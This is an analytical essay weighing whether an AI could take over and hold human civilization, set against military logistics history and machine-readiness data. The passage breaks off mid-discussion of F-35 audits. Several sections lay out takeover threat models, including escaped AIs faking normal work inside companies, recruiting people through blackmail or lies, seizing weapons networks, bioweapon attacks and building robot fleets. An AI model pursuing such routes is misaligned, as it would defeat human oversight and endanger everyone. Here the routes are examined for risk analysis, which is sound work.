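# Could an AI overpower and hold human civilization? The military and logistical evidence

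## The argument that taking over the world requires an army

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain effective power over human societies against human wishes, whether or not people die. Much of the research on this danger is about how an AI might come to pursue goals that its makers never intended, a fault known as misalignment. A separate question is whether a powerful AI, or many AIs working together, could overpower human civilization and hold it if they tried.

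Many people doubt on practical grounds that an AI could take over the world. Conquerors have needed soldiers to win, convoys to feed them and garrisons to hold the ground afterwards, and a computer program begins with none of these. The logistics argument is that AI takeover is hard because overpowering and holding humanity takes sustained physical force and everything that supports it.

Experts have not settled whether a superintelligent AI could overpower humanity. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute predict that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human minds, would kill everyone. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity among the questions the book leaves open. *The three main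 doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a similar divide among experts. Adherents of what it calls the dominance doctrine expect the first builder of superintelligence to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough superiority to neutralize every rival easily. Adherents of the extinction doctrine expect the AI itself to end up with that power. Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to do much of today's human work without yielding any military technology that lets one actor prevail over all the others. The logistics argument concerns whether intelligence can be turned into physical power, which is the step that divides these camps.

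In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into chains of premises, and compared those behind optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. The two sides disagreed about forecasts and causes, but seldom about current facts. One podcast is a narrow sample, but the finding fits this case well. Everyone agrees that today's AI systems don't command an army, and the dispute is over whether AI would need one to take over and how fast it could get one.

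### The premises and the terms

Written out in full, the argument has four premises.

1. Control needs force. Ruling people who object requires the ability to stop, punish or remove those who resist, wherever they live.
2. Force needs supply, repair and presence. Weapons use up fuel, ammunition and parts, they break, and they affect only the places they can reach.
3. An AI lacks these things at first. It exists as software on machines that other people own, power and guard.
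4. Acquiring them is slow and visible. Mines, factories and fleets of robots take time to build, and people who see them growing can step in while the AI is still weak.

If all of this holds, an AI trying to take over must either strike before it is ready or give humanity a long warning. Military history can help test whether control needs force and whether force needs supply. An AI lacks both today, but this could change without any act of aggression if governments and companies voluntarily hand their machines over to AI systems. The argument depends most on the claim about slowness, which is also the hardest to check because it concerns how fast a kind of agent that does not yet exist could build things.

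Sustainment is the military term for the supply, repair, transport and replacement that keep a force working after its first day. The support ratio is the number of people or machines behind the front for each one that fights, so at a ratio of three, 10,000 fighters need another 30,000 behind them. The mission capable rate is the share of time that a weapon can perform at least one of its assigned missions. At a rate of 50 per cent, about 50 of 100 aircraft are usable on an average day. Replacing soldiers with machines changes these quantities, but the force still needs support. An uncrewed ground vehicle is a remotely driven or partly autonomous land robot that mostly carries supplies, evacuates the wounded or fires weapons. It needs no food, but a person or another machine still has to charge, load and repair it.

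The word "takeover" also covers four tasks that call for different means. One is defeating armies, the task films show, in which an attacker destroys organized forces or makes them stop fighting. If the fight lasts, the defenders' surge capacity matters, which is how much more a society can produce for its defence within months or a few years of an emergency.

An attacker can disable a state with much less than an army. Command and control is the set of people, networks and procedures through which leaders authenticate orders and pass them to their forces. An attacker who breaks it may leave a government helpless even though its army is intact.

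Holding a population means getting people to obey day after day. Researchers who study occupation measure the effort by troop density, the number of security personnel, local and foreign, per 1,000 inhabitants of the controlled area. An outside power can reduce this effort by using auxiliaries, local people who fight, carry, supply or govern on its behalf. It can also coerce the population by punishment (hurting it until it yields) or by denial (removing its ability to win). The population can fight back through civil resistance, which is organized refusal without arms, such as strikes, boycotts, protest and non-cooperation.

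After taking over, an AI would face a problem that human conquerors seldom do, because it runs on chips and electricity that people make. Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation organization METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate this problem in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*. Cotra calls an AI "self-sufficient" if it could go on maintaining and enlarging its own population after every human had died. She thinks AI will more likely than not reach this point within ten years. Lee puts the chance at under 10 per cent within twenty years, with a median of fifty years and a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens. Cotra guesses that the current AI population depends on the work of tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. She would like somebody to map the whole production chain to replace her guess with a count.

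Success at one of these tasks can make another harder. An AI that killed nearly everyone would have no population to hold, but it would also have no one to run the power stations. If it kept people alive, the economy could keep running, but the AI would have to manage billions of potential resisters. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an essay from a forum on AI risk, argues that an AI without robots could destroy humanity and itself, or rule by enslaving people, but could not keep the planet once people were gone.

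### Who makes the argument

Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar, of the Australian National University, briefly make the physical half of this argument in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025). Much of the ethical debate about military AI concerns lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets by themselves. Dubber and Lazar point out that even if humans lost control of one, it would still depend on maintenance and deliveries of fuel and ammunition, and could do only so much damage before it ran out. They liken a single rogue platform to an industrial accident. They add that states can install physical controls and human overrides on strategic weapons such as nuclear missiles.

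The reasoning is sound for one machine but applies less well to a whole fleet that took its depots and repair shops with it. Dubber and Lazar raise it mainly as a contrast with cyberspace, the subject of their warning, where they think the limit does not apply. Software agents can copy themselves, move and strike without fuel, munitions or maintenance. Dubber and Lazar expect states to build such agents to attack electricity, fuel and water supplies, because threatening those services is a potent means of coercion. They judge that AI tools could already perform every stage of a cyberattack on their own or nearly so, except the last, in which the attacker decides what to do with the access it has gained.

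A program burns no fuel, but the servers it runs on need electricity, so an agent that brings down a power grid also cuts power to any copies of itself that depend on that grid. A cyber agent therefore looks well suited to disabling a state, but it is much less clear how it would keep control of a population or outlast one.

Some participants in internet forums that regularly discuss AI risk make a more general form of the argument. They hold that a good part of the estimated probability of doom rests on an unstated assumption that a superintelligence would make logistics trivial. The means usually proposed is molecular nanotechnology, microscopic self-replicating machines that could build almost anything from local materials, so that a force would not need supply lines. If an AI could design such machines in days, the second and fourth premises would be false. If the design took a year or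 more of laboratory trial and error, the AI would have to work through human industry in the meantime. People would then have time to catch it, confine it or bargain with it, and a failed attempt would leave the AI much worse off.

In one such exchange, the sceptic's opponent set aside nanotechnology and proposed a thought experiment in which all humans drop dead, leaving behind one AI of roughly John von Neumann's ability, running on a chip wired to a solar panel, with two remotely operated robots. The robots scavenge more chips and panels, build more robots and repeat the process. Solar panels can work for thirty years. The sceptic objected that power grits would collapse within days, then realized that the AI in the example did not use the grid, and conceded that it could rebuild supply chains slowly and painfully. The remaining disagreement is about speed. The thought experiment also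 omits most of the work of taking over, since it begins after an unexplained event has already removed every opponent.

Lee writes in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of the Yudkowsky and Soares book on his site Understanding AI, that a rogue AI would begin with a "massive material disadvantage" against governments and large companies. His example is Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and Alan Turing, whose intellectual work helped win the Second World War. Their work made Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman stronger, but none of the three scientists gained significant political power, because enriching uranium and intercepting German signals took resources that only a state could mobilize.

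### Several hundred million workers without bodies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote the most concrete reply in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He supposes that AIs will have only roughly the abilities of a person working remotely from a computer, that there will be a great many of them, and, for the sake of argument, that they will cooperate against humanity.

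The numbers come from the gap between the cost of training a system and the cost of running it. Using estimates from an earlier report by Cotra, Karnofsky assumes that the first human-level system arrives around 2036, takes about 10^30 computing operations to train and needs about 10^14 operations per second to run. Dividing one by the other gives

10^30 ÷ 10^14 per second = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years of work.

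Whoever trained the system could therefore use the same amount of computing again to run several hundred million copies for a year each. Karnofsky puts this at over 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then rent more hardware with money they earned and research how to use it more efficiently, which might bring their number into the billions.

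The estimated number of copies depends on the inputs. If running each copy takes ten times as much computing power, which is about the central estimate in Cotra's report, and the computing power used for training stays the same, the number falls to about 30 million. Karnofsky notes that using all of the report's central estimates would raise the figure instead. Even 30 million is more than ten times the size of the US armed forces, so the exact inputs matter less than what the copies could do.

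Karnofsky acknowledges that most of the servers would stand in a few places, where humans could switch them off or bomb them. The AIs would therefore need what he calls an "AI headquarters", property where they could safely run servers and factories, do research and build military equipment. He describes several ways to get one. Human allies, recruited through money, lies, blackmail or sincere promises of good treatment later, could buy land and rent servers in their own names. AIs inside a company could exploit holes in its security and use its machines for their own ends while faking the signs of normal work. AIs might also threaten political leaders or chief executives, or make a deal with a government. If they already operated drones and other military equipment, they could defend a piece of territory.

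The headquarters would then grow. It might acquire enough destructive power to deter attacks, as many small countries have, or it might go underground or split into many sites. The final attack could use overwhelming quantities of equipment, infiltration of everyone else's computers, biological weapons, or a mixture. Karnofsky also considers a world in which humans keep the number of AIs small. In that world, one escaped system could break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit a few helpers, and rent computing power under cover of an ordinary business, such as a trading firm.

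With a headcount like this, such an attacker might not be short of skilled thinking. Hundreds of millions of tireless workers could plan, write code, search for security holes, trade, answer messages and steer vehicles remotely. They would far outnumber the analysts in a government ministry, and human defenders who had to read their output would fall behind.

The comparison with the US military is less apt because its headcount includes mechanics, truck drivers, loaders and infantry. A copy on a server can do the paperwork for an engine overhaul and talk somebody through it, but it cannot do the physical work. When a force is short of manual labour, going from one planner per mechanic to a hundred gets few more engines repaired. The copies also need data centres, cooling, replacement chips and a great deal of electricity, and a headquarters that housed them would need delivery roads and power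 lines like any other large industrial site. Karnofsky lists ways to acquire such a site but says little about keeping it supplied.

His treatment of rival AIs is also questionable. He answers the objection that many companies and governments would have their own AIs by saying that a balance of power does not help if the AIs coordinate with one another, but this restates his premise. Lee expects competing laboratories to release systems of similar ability within months of the first, and expects humans to be able to use some of them for defence. If Lee is right, some of the several hundred million AIs would be fighting on the human side.

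### Four routes that avoid conquest

At least one version of Karnofsky's scenario still includes something like an army. Other pessimists think it is misleading to picture a takeover as a conquest at all. Their proposals amount to four routes to takeover, each of which is an objection to a different part of the logistics argument.

An AI might not need to build an army, because states already have missiles, drones and depots that it could capture by taking control of their networks. Karnofsky thinks this is possible if AIs greatly outnumber cybersecurity workers and the AIs meant to help those workers join the attack. But a captured force works only as long as its crews, fuel suppliers and repair staff keep working, and most of them are human and may notice who is giving the orders. Even the forum essay on robotic infrastructure, which is pessimistic, argues that a direct seizure of nuclear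 weapons is unlikely because nuclear forces are conservative and afraid of hackers. In its scenario, the AI takes over a country first and obtains the warheads that way.

The second route is to recruit people, who can do physical work immediately. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI could pay, blackmail or trick people, or simply ask them, and they recall crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. They also mention the users who protested when OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of ChatGPT, and a language model that unintentionally drew hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that did not exist. These cases show that software can move crowds when people have nothing to lose by going along, but they are poor evidence that people would risk their lives for it. The crime bosses are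 a better comparison, though each of them had built an organization face to face before he went to prison. The number of recruits an AI would need depends heavily on its aim, and seizing a single state from within may take surprisingly few. Cotra similarly argues that if automation of the physical economy ever cuts the number of people needed to keep AI systems running to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors would be enough.

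The third route is mass killing, in which the AI gives up on control and so needs no force to maintain it. Yudkowsky and Soares think it possible that a superintelligence would need only a couple of assistants with access to a biological laboratory. Even if carrying out such an attack would not help the AI, threatening one might make governments yield. Troop density does not matter when nobody is left to police, which is the most direct answer to the view that takeover means occupation. The AI would still have to survive afterwards, however. If it released a pandemic while it relied on tens of millions of human workers, it would destroy its own supply chain, and any survivors would have reason to destroy what remained of it. The timing therefore depends on when robots could replace those workers, unless the AI does not care whether it survives.

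That points to the fourth route, in which AIs build the machines openly, with human consent, before any conflict begins. One ending of the scenario *AI 2027* follows this route. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that car factories, which already handle similar components, would switch to making robots, much as wartime governments converted civilian plants to make weapons, and that a robot economy would appear within months. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI companies to put their systems in charge of robot fleets and to congratulate themselves on their boldness. In the podcast transcript *Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, Yudkowsky adds that an AI able to act through people would still want a physical presence of its own.

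This route challenges the logistics argument more than the others do because it remains possible even if nearly all of that argument is correct. Control may need force, force may need supply, and building both may take years in full public view. But people would approve of the buildup because the robots would be useful and profitable, so its visibility would not protect them. The remaining question is how long the buildup would take. Cotra says that manufacturers now make humanoid robots by the thousands or tens of thousands, and thinks that poor control software holds them back more than poor bodies. Lee expects ten to twenty years between a robot that truly matches a person and 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable copies of it. A robot cannot replace a worker if it has to return to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has worn out. He also recalls a firm whose sidewalk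 delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier but still had not.

An AI could also combine these routes. In the forum essay, an AI gains power in one country through human puppets, builds a robot economy there, and then attacks the rest of the world with engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and drone swarms. According to the essay, construction would take about a year, chip factories would be the main difficulty, and the country would be most exposed to foreign attack during that year. An essay written to show how an AI could kill everyone therefore includes the third and fourth premises of the logistics argument.

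### An opponent whose moves nobody can predict

Yudkowsky and Soares have a reply that does not depend on any of these routes. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* they compare a superintelligence with Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. A person playing Stockfish cannot predict its moves, since that would take equal skill, but can easily predict that it will win. Similarly, they argue, humans may be unable to say how a superintelligence would defeat them and still have good reason to expect defeat, so it is unreasonable to demand a detailed plan.

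The reply shows that being unable to think of a way does not prove there is none, but it does not show that a way exists. Confidence in Stockfish rests on its enormous record of wins against strong players, and there is no such record for takeovers. Lee adds that chess rewards intelligence unusually well. Both sides see the whole board, the rules are simple enough to calculate many moves ahead, and the players begin with equal forces, so a small edge in skill can decide the game. The equal forces matter most here, because under the rules of chess a player reduced to a bare king cannot checkmate anyone, however skilled. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* draws a similar lesson from the game. Its author would bet his or her life savings on the program AlphaZero against all the world's grandmasters working together, but still concludes that superintelligence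 is not omnipotence.

The chess analogy brings the dispute back to the logistics argument, which is about how much material an AI starts with and how much it can gain before anyone objects. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that money, persuadable people and badly secured computers are already a great deal of material.

Critics also complain that a claim of this form is hard to test. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, call the work of Yudkowsky and Soares "fundamentally untestable" and note that one of the three parts of the pair's book is a story about a fictional AI named Sable. The three critics run an AI company, so they have a stake in the outcome, and they mainly dispute the claim about misalignment. But their complaint applies here too, because if failure to find a workable method doesn't count against the prediction, no study of methods can.

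However, someone who expects AI to keep improving and humans to stay in control is also making a forecast that can't be tested until the end. But the intermediate steps can be observed. Barnett and colleagues themselves describe a long continuum between an agent with no power and one that could take over the world, and they place Microsoft somewhere in the middle, as hard to shut down but unable to conquer anybody. If AI systems pass through that range gradually, people can track how many robots the systems operate, which networks they can enter and how many human workers they still depend on.

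### What a written scenario can show

Nobody has seen an AI takeover, so pessimists make much of their case through stories, such as those of Sable and Karnofsky's headquarters. A scenario that is consistent with itself and with what is known about the world refutes the claim that takeover is impossible. Writing a scenario down also exposes missing steps. In the exchange about the solar-powered chip, the two sides found out what they disagreed about only when one of them asked where the electricity came from. Karnofsky's scenario similarly does not explain who delivers replacement chips to the headquarters.

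A scenario cannot show how likely its ending is. Each added detail makes it more vivid but less probable. If a plan has ten steps, and each has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding given that the earlier ones did, the whole plan succeeds about 35 per cent of the time. Sceptics who consider only one plan underestimate the risk, because an attacker needs only one of several to work. Five independent routes with a 10 per cent chance each would give about a 41 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. These figures are illustrative, and it is doubtful that the routes would be independent. Whichever route it took, an AI that meant to outlive its victory would need working power stations and chip factories the day after, so every route would fail if it could not run them.

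## Campaign records: how supply has limited armies

An army can fight only as far away as its transport can feed it, and the transport consumes supplies too. Suppose a mule, wagon or truck sets out with a load L and uses up an amount c of that load each day. To supply an army d days away, it has to travel d days out and d days back, so it consumes 2cd on the way and delivers

L − 2cd.

Delivery falls to zero when the distance d reaches L/2c. Extra mules deliver more within that limit but do not extend it, because each one also eats.

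According to *Logistics, How Did They Do It, Part I* (2022) by Bret Devereaux, a historian who writes the blog ACOUP, a pack mule carries about 130 kg and eats 2.25 kg of barley a day if it can graze by the road, plus 4.5 kg of hay if it cannot. With grazing, a mule that walks ten days each way delivers 130 − 2 × 2.25 × 10 = 85 kg, enough to feed about 60 soldiers for one day. At about 29 days each way, it eats its whole load and delivers nothing. Without grazing, it reaches that limit at just under ten days. *acoup logistics* (2024), a set of notes on Devereaux's posts, gives the pace of marching armies as 8 to 12 miles a day, so the two limits are very roughly 290 and 100 miles. If the mule must carry its own water as well as barley and hay, the limit drops below two days, based on the figure of about 30 litres a day from History Hit's *How Did Alexander the Great Sustain His Army?*.

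Depots partly overcome this limit. If one team of mules hauls supplies half of the distance L/2c and a second team takes them the rest of the way, each team delivers half of what it loaded, so a quarter of the original load arrives where a single team would have delivered nothing. More depots can extend the distance further, but the number of animals needed grows steeply. The number of wagons needed also grows steeply when they travel with the army. Devereaux cites a calculation by the historian Kenneth Chase in which one wagon doubles the range of thirty infantrymen from 120 to 240 miles. Reaching about 400 miles takes six wagons, and doubling the range again takes more wagons than men. Boats are the exception because they need no feed, but they require navigable water.

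A truck burns a small part of its load as fuel, so time limits it long before fuel does. A fleet can do only so much hauling in a day, measured in tonne-kilometres (one tonne moved one kilometre), and dividing that amount by the army's daily needs gives its reach. H.G.W. Davie supplies the figures for Germany's long-haul truck fleet of 1941 in *The Influence of Railways on Military Operations in the Russo-German War 1941–1945* (2017). The fleet could carry 60,000 tonnes at once, which came to 9 million tonne-kilometres a day, and the invading army needed 32,000 tonnes a day:

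9,000,000 ÷ 32,000 ≈ 280 km.

At twice that distance the same trucks could deliver only half of what the army needed.

### Three historians on what armies carried

Donald Engels applied this kind of arithmetic to Alexander's campaigns in *Alexander the Great and the Logistics of the Macedonian Army* (1978). Ancient writers say almost nothing about supplies, so Engels began with the terrain, worked out what the army could have eaten there, and then looked in the texts for confirmation. He concluded that any army without motor vehicles could draw supplies overland only from within four days' travel, and could carry no more than seven to ten days' provisions itself. He also used this method to argue that Alexander could not have returned from the oracle at Siwah straight across the Egyptian desert, and must have gone back along the coast.

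Engels's exact numbers are less certain. Bagnall (1980), in *Review of Alexander the Great and the Logistics of the Macedonian Army*, accepts the general principles but thinks Engels made the army too large because he assumed no losses where the sources record none. Devereaux calls Engels's book the standard reference, though dated, and objects to its use of American Civil War rations to estimate Macedonian ones. Engels's four-day limit is also less than half the limit Devereaux gives for a mule that doesn't graze. Estimates of how far an army could travel depend heavily on assumptions about fodder, water and loads.

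Martin van Creveld's *Supplying War* (1977) covers Europe from the seventeenth century to 1944 and argues that armies lived off the land for most of that time. According to a summary on the history blog Book and Sword, an army could carry all its own ammunition, so it mainly needed food and fodder, which it could find as long as it kept moving and did not grow too big. In the war of 1870–71, the Prussians fired only 56 rifle rounds per infantryman, fewer than they had brought with them. A hungry army tended to move on to country it had not yet stripped, and it got into trouble when it had to stop for a siege.

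By 1914 armies had come to need a continuous flow of shells, spare parts and replacement equipment, which no village could provide. The Germans who invaded France in 1914 and the Soviet Union in 1941 still took most of their food from the countryside, but their ammunition and fuel had to come from home. Armies used better transport to adopt weapons that consumed more, so they remained dependent on supply.

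John Lynn, the editor of *Feeding Mars*, thinks van Creveld's book makes a good point but overstates how little changed before 1914 and leaves out naval warfare and the American experience. He also objects that "living off the land" covers very different practices, from plunder to regular contracts with merchants. Unlike an army that loots barns, one that buys flour through contractors depends on a functioning economy. Lynn adds that armies had to draw bread from magazines, their prepared stores, because villages had too few ovens.

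Lynn argues that fodder made up 90 per cent of an early modern army's needs, so a modern army's fuel is a smaller burden by comparison. In a review of *Supplying War* for its fortieth anniversary, Davie recalculates the share for the months after the harvest and gets 78 per cent by weight. But horses ate what grew near the camp, while bread might come from a depot 50 miles away. Once weight is multiplied by distance, the soldiers' food makes up about three quarters of the hauling. Even a heavy need is easy to meet if the supplies are already there, which matters a good deal for machines that can recharge from a local grid.

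### Moscow twice, and the German border

In June 1812 Napoleon crossed the river Niemen into Russia. Charles Joseph Minard's 1869 chart of the campaign shows 422,000 men crossing, 100,000 reaching Moscow and about 10,000 coming back. Supply accounts for only part of the losses on the way in, which also include battle deaths, desertion, disease and troops left to guard the flanks. But Devereaux's figures indicate how little wagons could have helped. A large two-horse wagon carries about a tonne, and its horses and driver eat about 10 kg a day if there is grass. Its limit is 50 days, or some 500 miles at a marching army's pace, which is less than the distance from the Niemen to Moscow. Without grass, the team eats twice as much and the limit falls to 25 days, or about 250 miles.

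Napoleon therefore had to find food in Russia, and he entered it before the harvest, when food stores were low. An army of 90,000 could live off a province of the Low Countries, where there were about 50 people per square kilometre around 1700. Napoleon's army was several times larger and marched through much more sparsely populated country. It reached Moscow, but the Tsar refused to make peace, and the army had to go home along a route it had already stripped of food.

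The German plan of 1941 took the 280 km limit into account. Trucks would supply a first round of battles from the border, while engineers repaired the railways so that a forward base near Minsk could supply a second round. The Germans reached Smolensk by early August, but even after pausing for more than a month they had not brought up enough supplies to advance on Moscow. Their trucks were also wearing out. By rough tallies, the army had lost about a quarter of its motor vehicles by August and nearly half by November, and losing half its trucks would halve the distance over which they could supply it.

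Davie attributes the Germans' railway problems to neglected repairs rather than to the track gauge, which popular accounts often blame. Soviet rails lay farther apart than German ones, so German trains could not run on them until engineers had moved a rail. The engineers did this quickly, converting 16,148 km of track by 8 August, including 4,414 km in the central sector, where the line from the Polish border to Moscow was 1,070 km long. But in their hurry they left the signals, telephones and engine depots unrepaired. Steam locomotives need water, coal and maintenance at regular intervals, and each depot that the retreating Soviets wrecked put about 100 km of line out of use. By February 1942 at least 70 per cent of the German locomotives had broken down. Davie (2024) gives the same explanation in a later research note, and adds that the campaign went on much later than the Germans had expected.

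The delay also had causes other than supply. Megargee writes in *Rejecting Catastrophe* that German planners thought the Red Army had 2 million men when it had over 5 million. They had prepared for a war that would end before the trucks and trains gave out, but the Red Army was too large to defeat that quickly.

The Allies in France in 1944 had plenty of fuel, but it was far from the front. Bayles (1990), in *Fueling Operational Maneuver*, reports that more than 25 million gallons lay in depots in Normandy while the armies were 250 miles away. According to HistoryNet, the two leading American armies together used 800,000 gallons a day, so the depots held about a month's supply. The truck convoys that carried it forward burned some 300,000 gallons a day. To find enough trucks, commanders took them from artillery and engineer units and put off building the pipelines that would have moved fuel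 more efficiently.

Ruppenthal, in *Logistics and the Broad-Front Strategy*, attributes the shortage to the Allied armies advancing much faster than planned. Planners had expected the Germans to defend each river in turn and had allowed time to repair railways and stock depots behind the front. Instead, the armies took 19 days to cover ground for which the plan had allowed 260. By September they were receiving about half of the supplies they needed. Three newly arrived divisions stood idle so that their trucks could carry supplies for the others, and Eisenhower refused to drive deep into Germany until the port of Antwerp was open. The shortage delayed the Allied victory but did not prevent it, because Germany was too weak to use the pause to reverse the war.

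### Kyiv, 2022

Most of these explanations came after the event, when it is easy to find a supply problem behind any defeat. But three months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Alex Vershinin, an American army officer, argued that the Russian army lacked the trucks to supply an offensive more than 90 miles from its depots (*Feeding the Bear*, War on the Rocks, 2021). He assumed that a truck travels at 45 miles per hour and takes an hour to load and an hour to unload. It can then make three trips a day to troops 45 miles away, two at 90 miles and one at 180. An army with just enough trucks to supply its troops at 45 miles could deliver only two thirds of what they need at 90 miles and one third at 180. Russia's heavy use of artillery made this worse, because reloading a single rocket launcher takes a full truckload.

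Devereaux recommended Vershinin's article in *Gap Week* (2021) but was not sure he would risk the Baltic states on its conclusions. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine supported much of Vershinin's reasoning. Some Russian forces advanced up to 120 miles in two days and then halted, according to Modern War Institute's *Russia's logistical problems may slow down Russia's advance*. Units ran short of food, fuel and ammunition and had to forage. Russia withdrew from the Kyiv region after about four weeks.

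Vershinin's distance limit does not fully explain the early failure, however. He wrote mainly about the Baltic states and Poland, and Kyiv is less than 100 miles from the Belarusian border, close to the range at which he thought supply would still work. But his estimate assumed clear roads and undamaged bridges. At 15 miles per hour instead of 45, a round trip to troops 90 miles away would take 14 hours instead of six, so Ukrainian resistance and traffic jams could make the limit much shorter. CNA's *Russian Military Logistics in the Ukraine War* (2023) attributes much of the early failure to a plan that sent columns along many routes at once. Deliveries improved after commanders simplified the supply chains and moved depots closer to the front. The Russian army could therefore keep fighting for years, though over shorter distances than it had first attempted.

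### Armies that escaped the limit

The Mongols are the usual counterexample. They conquered lands across Asia without railways or regular convoys. Steppe ponies can live on grass alone, while the larger horses of farming societies also need grain. In good pasture, c is therefore close to zero and the formula sets no limit. Horse nomads could also ride about 60 miles a day, roughly six times as far as an army on foot. But they still depended on grass, and a force that had to stay in one place would eventually graze it bare.

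Armies without such horses could take what they needed from the people they conquered. In *Logistics, How Did They Do It, Part III* (2022), Devereaux compares the arrival of an army to a "rolling calamity" for the peasants. Plunder from one conquest could therefore supply the next, as long as the army had another unplundered district to enter. Ruling a district permanently required gentler treatment, because farmers who have lost their seed corn grow nothing the next year.

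A short war may also end before supply matters. Prussian and later German commanders planned for this, giving soldiers enough concentrated food to advance for over three weeks without support. In Poland in 1939 and France in 1940, the fighting was over before engineers had finished repairing the railways. An AI that could win in days would not need a supply system built to last for years. But the German generals also expected a short war when they invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, and their earlier victories had given them little reason to doubt it. That war lasted until 1945.

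### What changes for machines

An army without soldiers would need no food, but it would still need fuel and ammunition. Van Creveld put food at only 8 to 12 per cent of supplies by the end of the Second World War. Bayles cites an estimate that a single American mechanized division in combat uses over 360,000 gallons of fuel a day. Uncrewed weapons may be smaller and lighter than tanks and so use much less fuel, which would reduce supply needs more than eliminating rations would.

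The formula for mules also applies to battery-powered carriers, with stored energy in place of barley. A carrier that can recharge on the way is more like a steppe pony, which grazes as it travels. An industrial country has electrical outlets almost everywhere, so a robot force might live off the land more easily than any army since 1914, though defenders could cut the power. Spare parts and ammunition are harder to find locally, unless the machines are models that local people already use and repair. A data link weighs nothing, but it needs antennas and powered relays, and an enemy can jam it.

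Better planning can relax a tonnage limit because armies waste much of their transport, and an AI might be very good at such planning. During the American Civil War, the engineer Herman Haupt rescued the Union's military railways largely by forbidding officers to delay trains. In 1941, the German transport officer for the central sector did not realize until August that running 24 trains a day required unloading each one at the end of its journey. Soviet railways increased their traffic by 140 per cent between 1928 and 1940, and by one estimate about half of the increase came from better use of the same equipment. During the war, the Red Army sent ammunition to the sectors where attacks were succeeding and let quiet sectors go short, while the Germans supplied all their divisions more or less equally.

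Vershinin's figures give a rough idea of the possible gains. If perfect organization made loading and unloading instant, a truck could deliver twice as much in a day at 45 miles, but only a quarter more at 180 miles, because it already spends most of its time on the road. Driverless trucks that ran around the clock, instead of for 12 hours, could double the total again. With both changes, a truck would make three trips a day at 180 miles, as many as Vershinin's human drivers make at 45. This fourfold increase in reach ignores refuelling, breakdowns, traffic and enemy fire. Van Creveld is sceptical of detailed planning for a different reason. The Allied plan of 1944 was extremely thorough, but it failed because the Germans did not behave as the planners had assumed.

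All of these limits apply to a force that sets out from a base, which an AI might not need to do. If people had already installed robots in every large city, the distance d would be close to zero on the first day, and each robot would start near the chargers and workshops that already served it. Roads would then matter less than the factories that made the robots' parts, and anyone who could stop those factories could wait for the robots to wear out.

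## Readiness audits and failure data: what machines need to keep working

Engineers describe how well a machine lasts with two averages. Mean time between failures (MTBF) is the average working time from one breakdown to the next, and mean time to repair (MTTR) is the average time it takes to get the machine working again. Together they give availability, the share of time for which the machine is usable:

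availability = MTBF ÷ (MTBF + MTTR).

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI runs 100,000 robots around the clock, and that each fails after 100 working hours on average and takes 5 hours to repair. Availability is 100 ÷ 105, or about 95 per cent, so some 4,800 robots are in repair at any moment. About 950 break down every hour. If each repair occupies one technician, the fleet needs 4,800 technicians on duty at all times. A person works perhaps 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so the AI would need about 20,000 technicians, or one for every five robots, not counting the people who make or deliver parts.

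The five-hour repair time applies only if the right part is already on the shelf. If it isn't, the robot is also down while it waits for the part, and a long wait adds more downtime than the repair. The table uses the same illustrative robots and changes only the delivery of parts.

| Wait for parts | Average time out of service | Availability | Robots out of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 hours | 95% | 4,800 |
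| One failure in ten waits a week | 22 hours | 82% | 17,900 |
| Every failure waits a day | 29 hours | 78% | 22,500 |
| One failure in ten waits 30 days | 77 hours | 57% | 43,500 |
| Every failure waits a week | 173 hours | 37% | 63,400 |

In the bottom row, technicians who worked twice as fast would raise availability by less than half a percentage point.

### What the auditors found

Armed forces usually report readiness as the mission capable rate, the share of time a weapon can perform at least one of its missions. The full mission capable rate is the share of time it can perform all of them. For American aircraft, both rates exclude planes at a depot for major work, so they overstate the readiness of the whole fleet.

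Anyone who puts the Pentagon's published repair times into the formula will also overestimate how many aircraft can fly. The Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), counts only active maintenance in its MTTR, including the hours that stealth coatings take to cure. The average excludes time spent waiting for parts, such as a month for a pump.

The most detailed public audits concern the F-35, a stealth fighter flown by the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviews it every year. According to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), the mission capable rate fell from 67 per cent in fiscal year 2021 to 44 per cent in 2025, and the full mission capable rate fell from 38 to 25 per cent. Over the same years the fleet grew from about 450 aircraft to more than 800, so the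 number that could fly a mission on an average day rose only from roughly 300 to 350. Some of the 2025 decline reflects an unusual problem with new jets, which Air Force officials told GAO they had accepted before the software needed for missions was ready.

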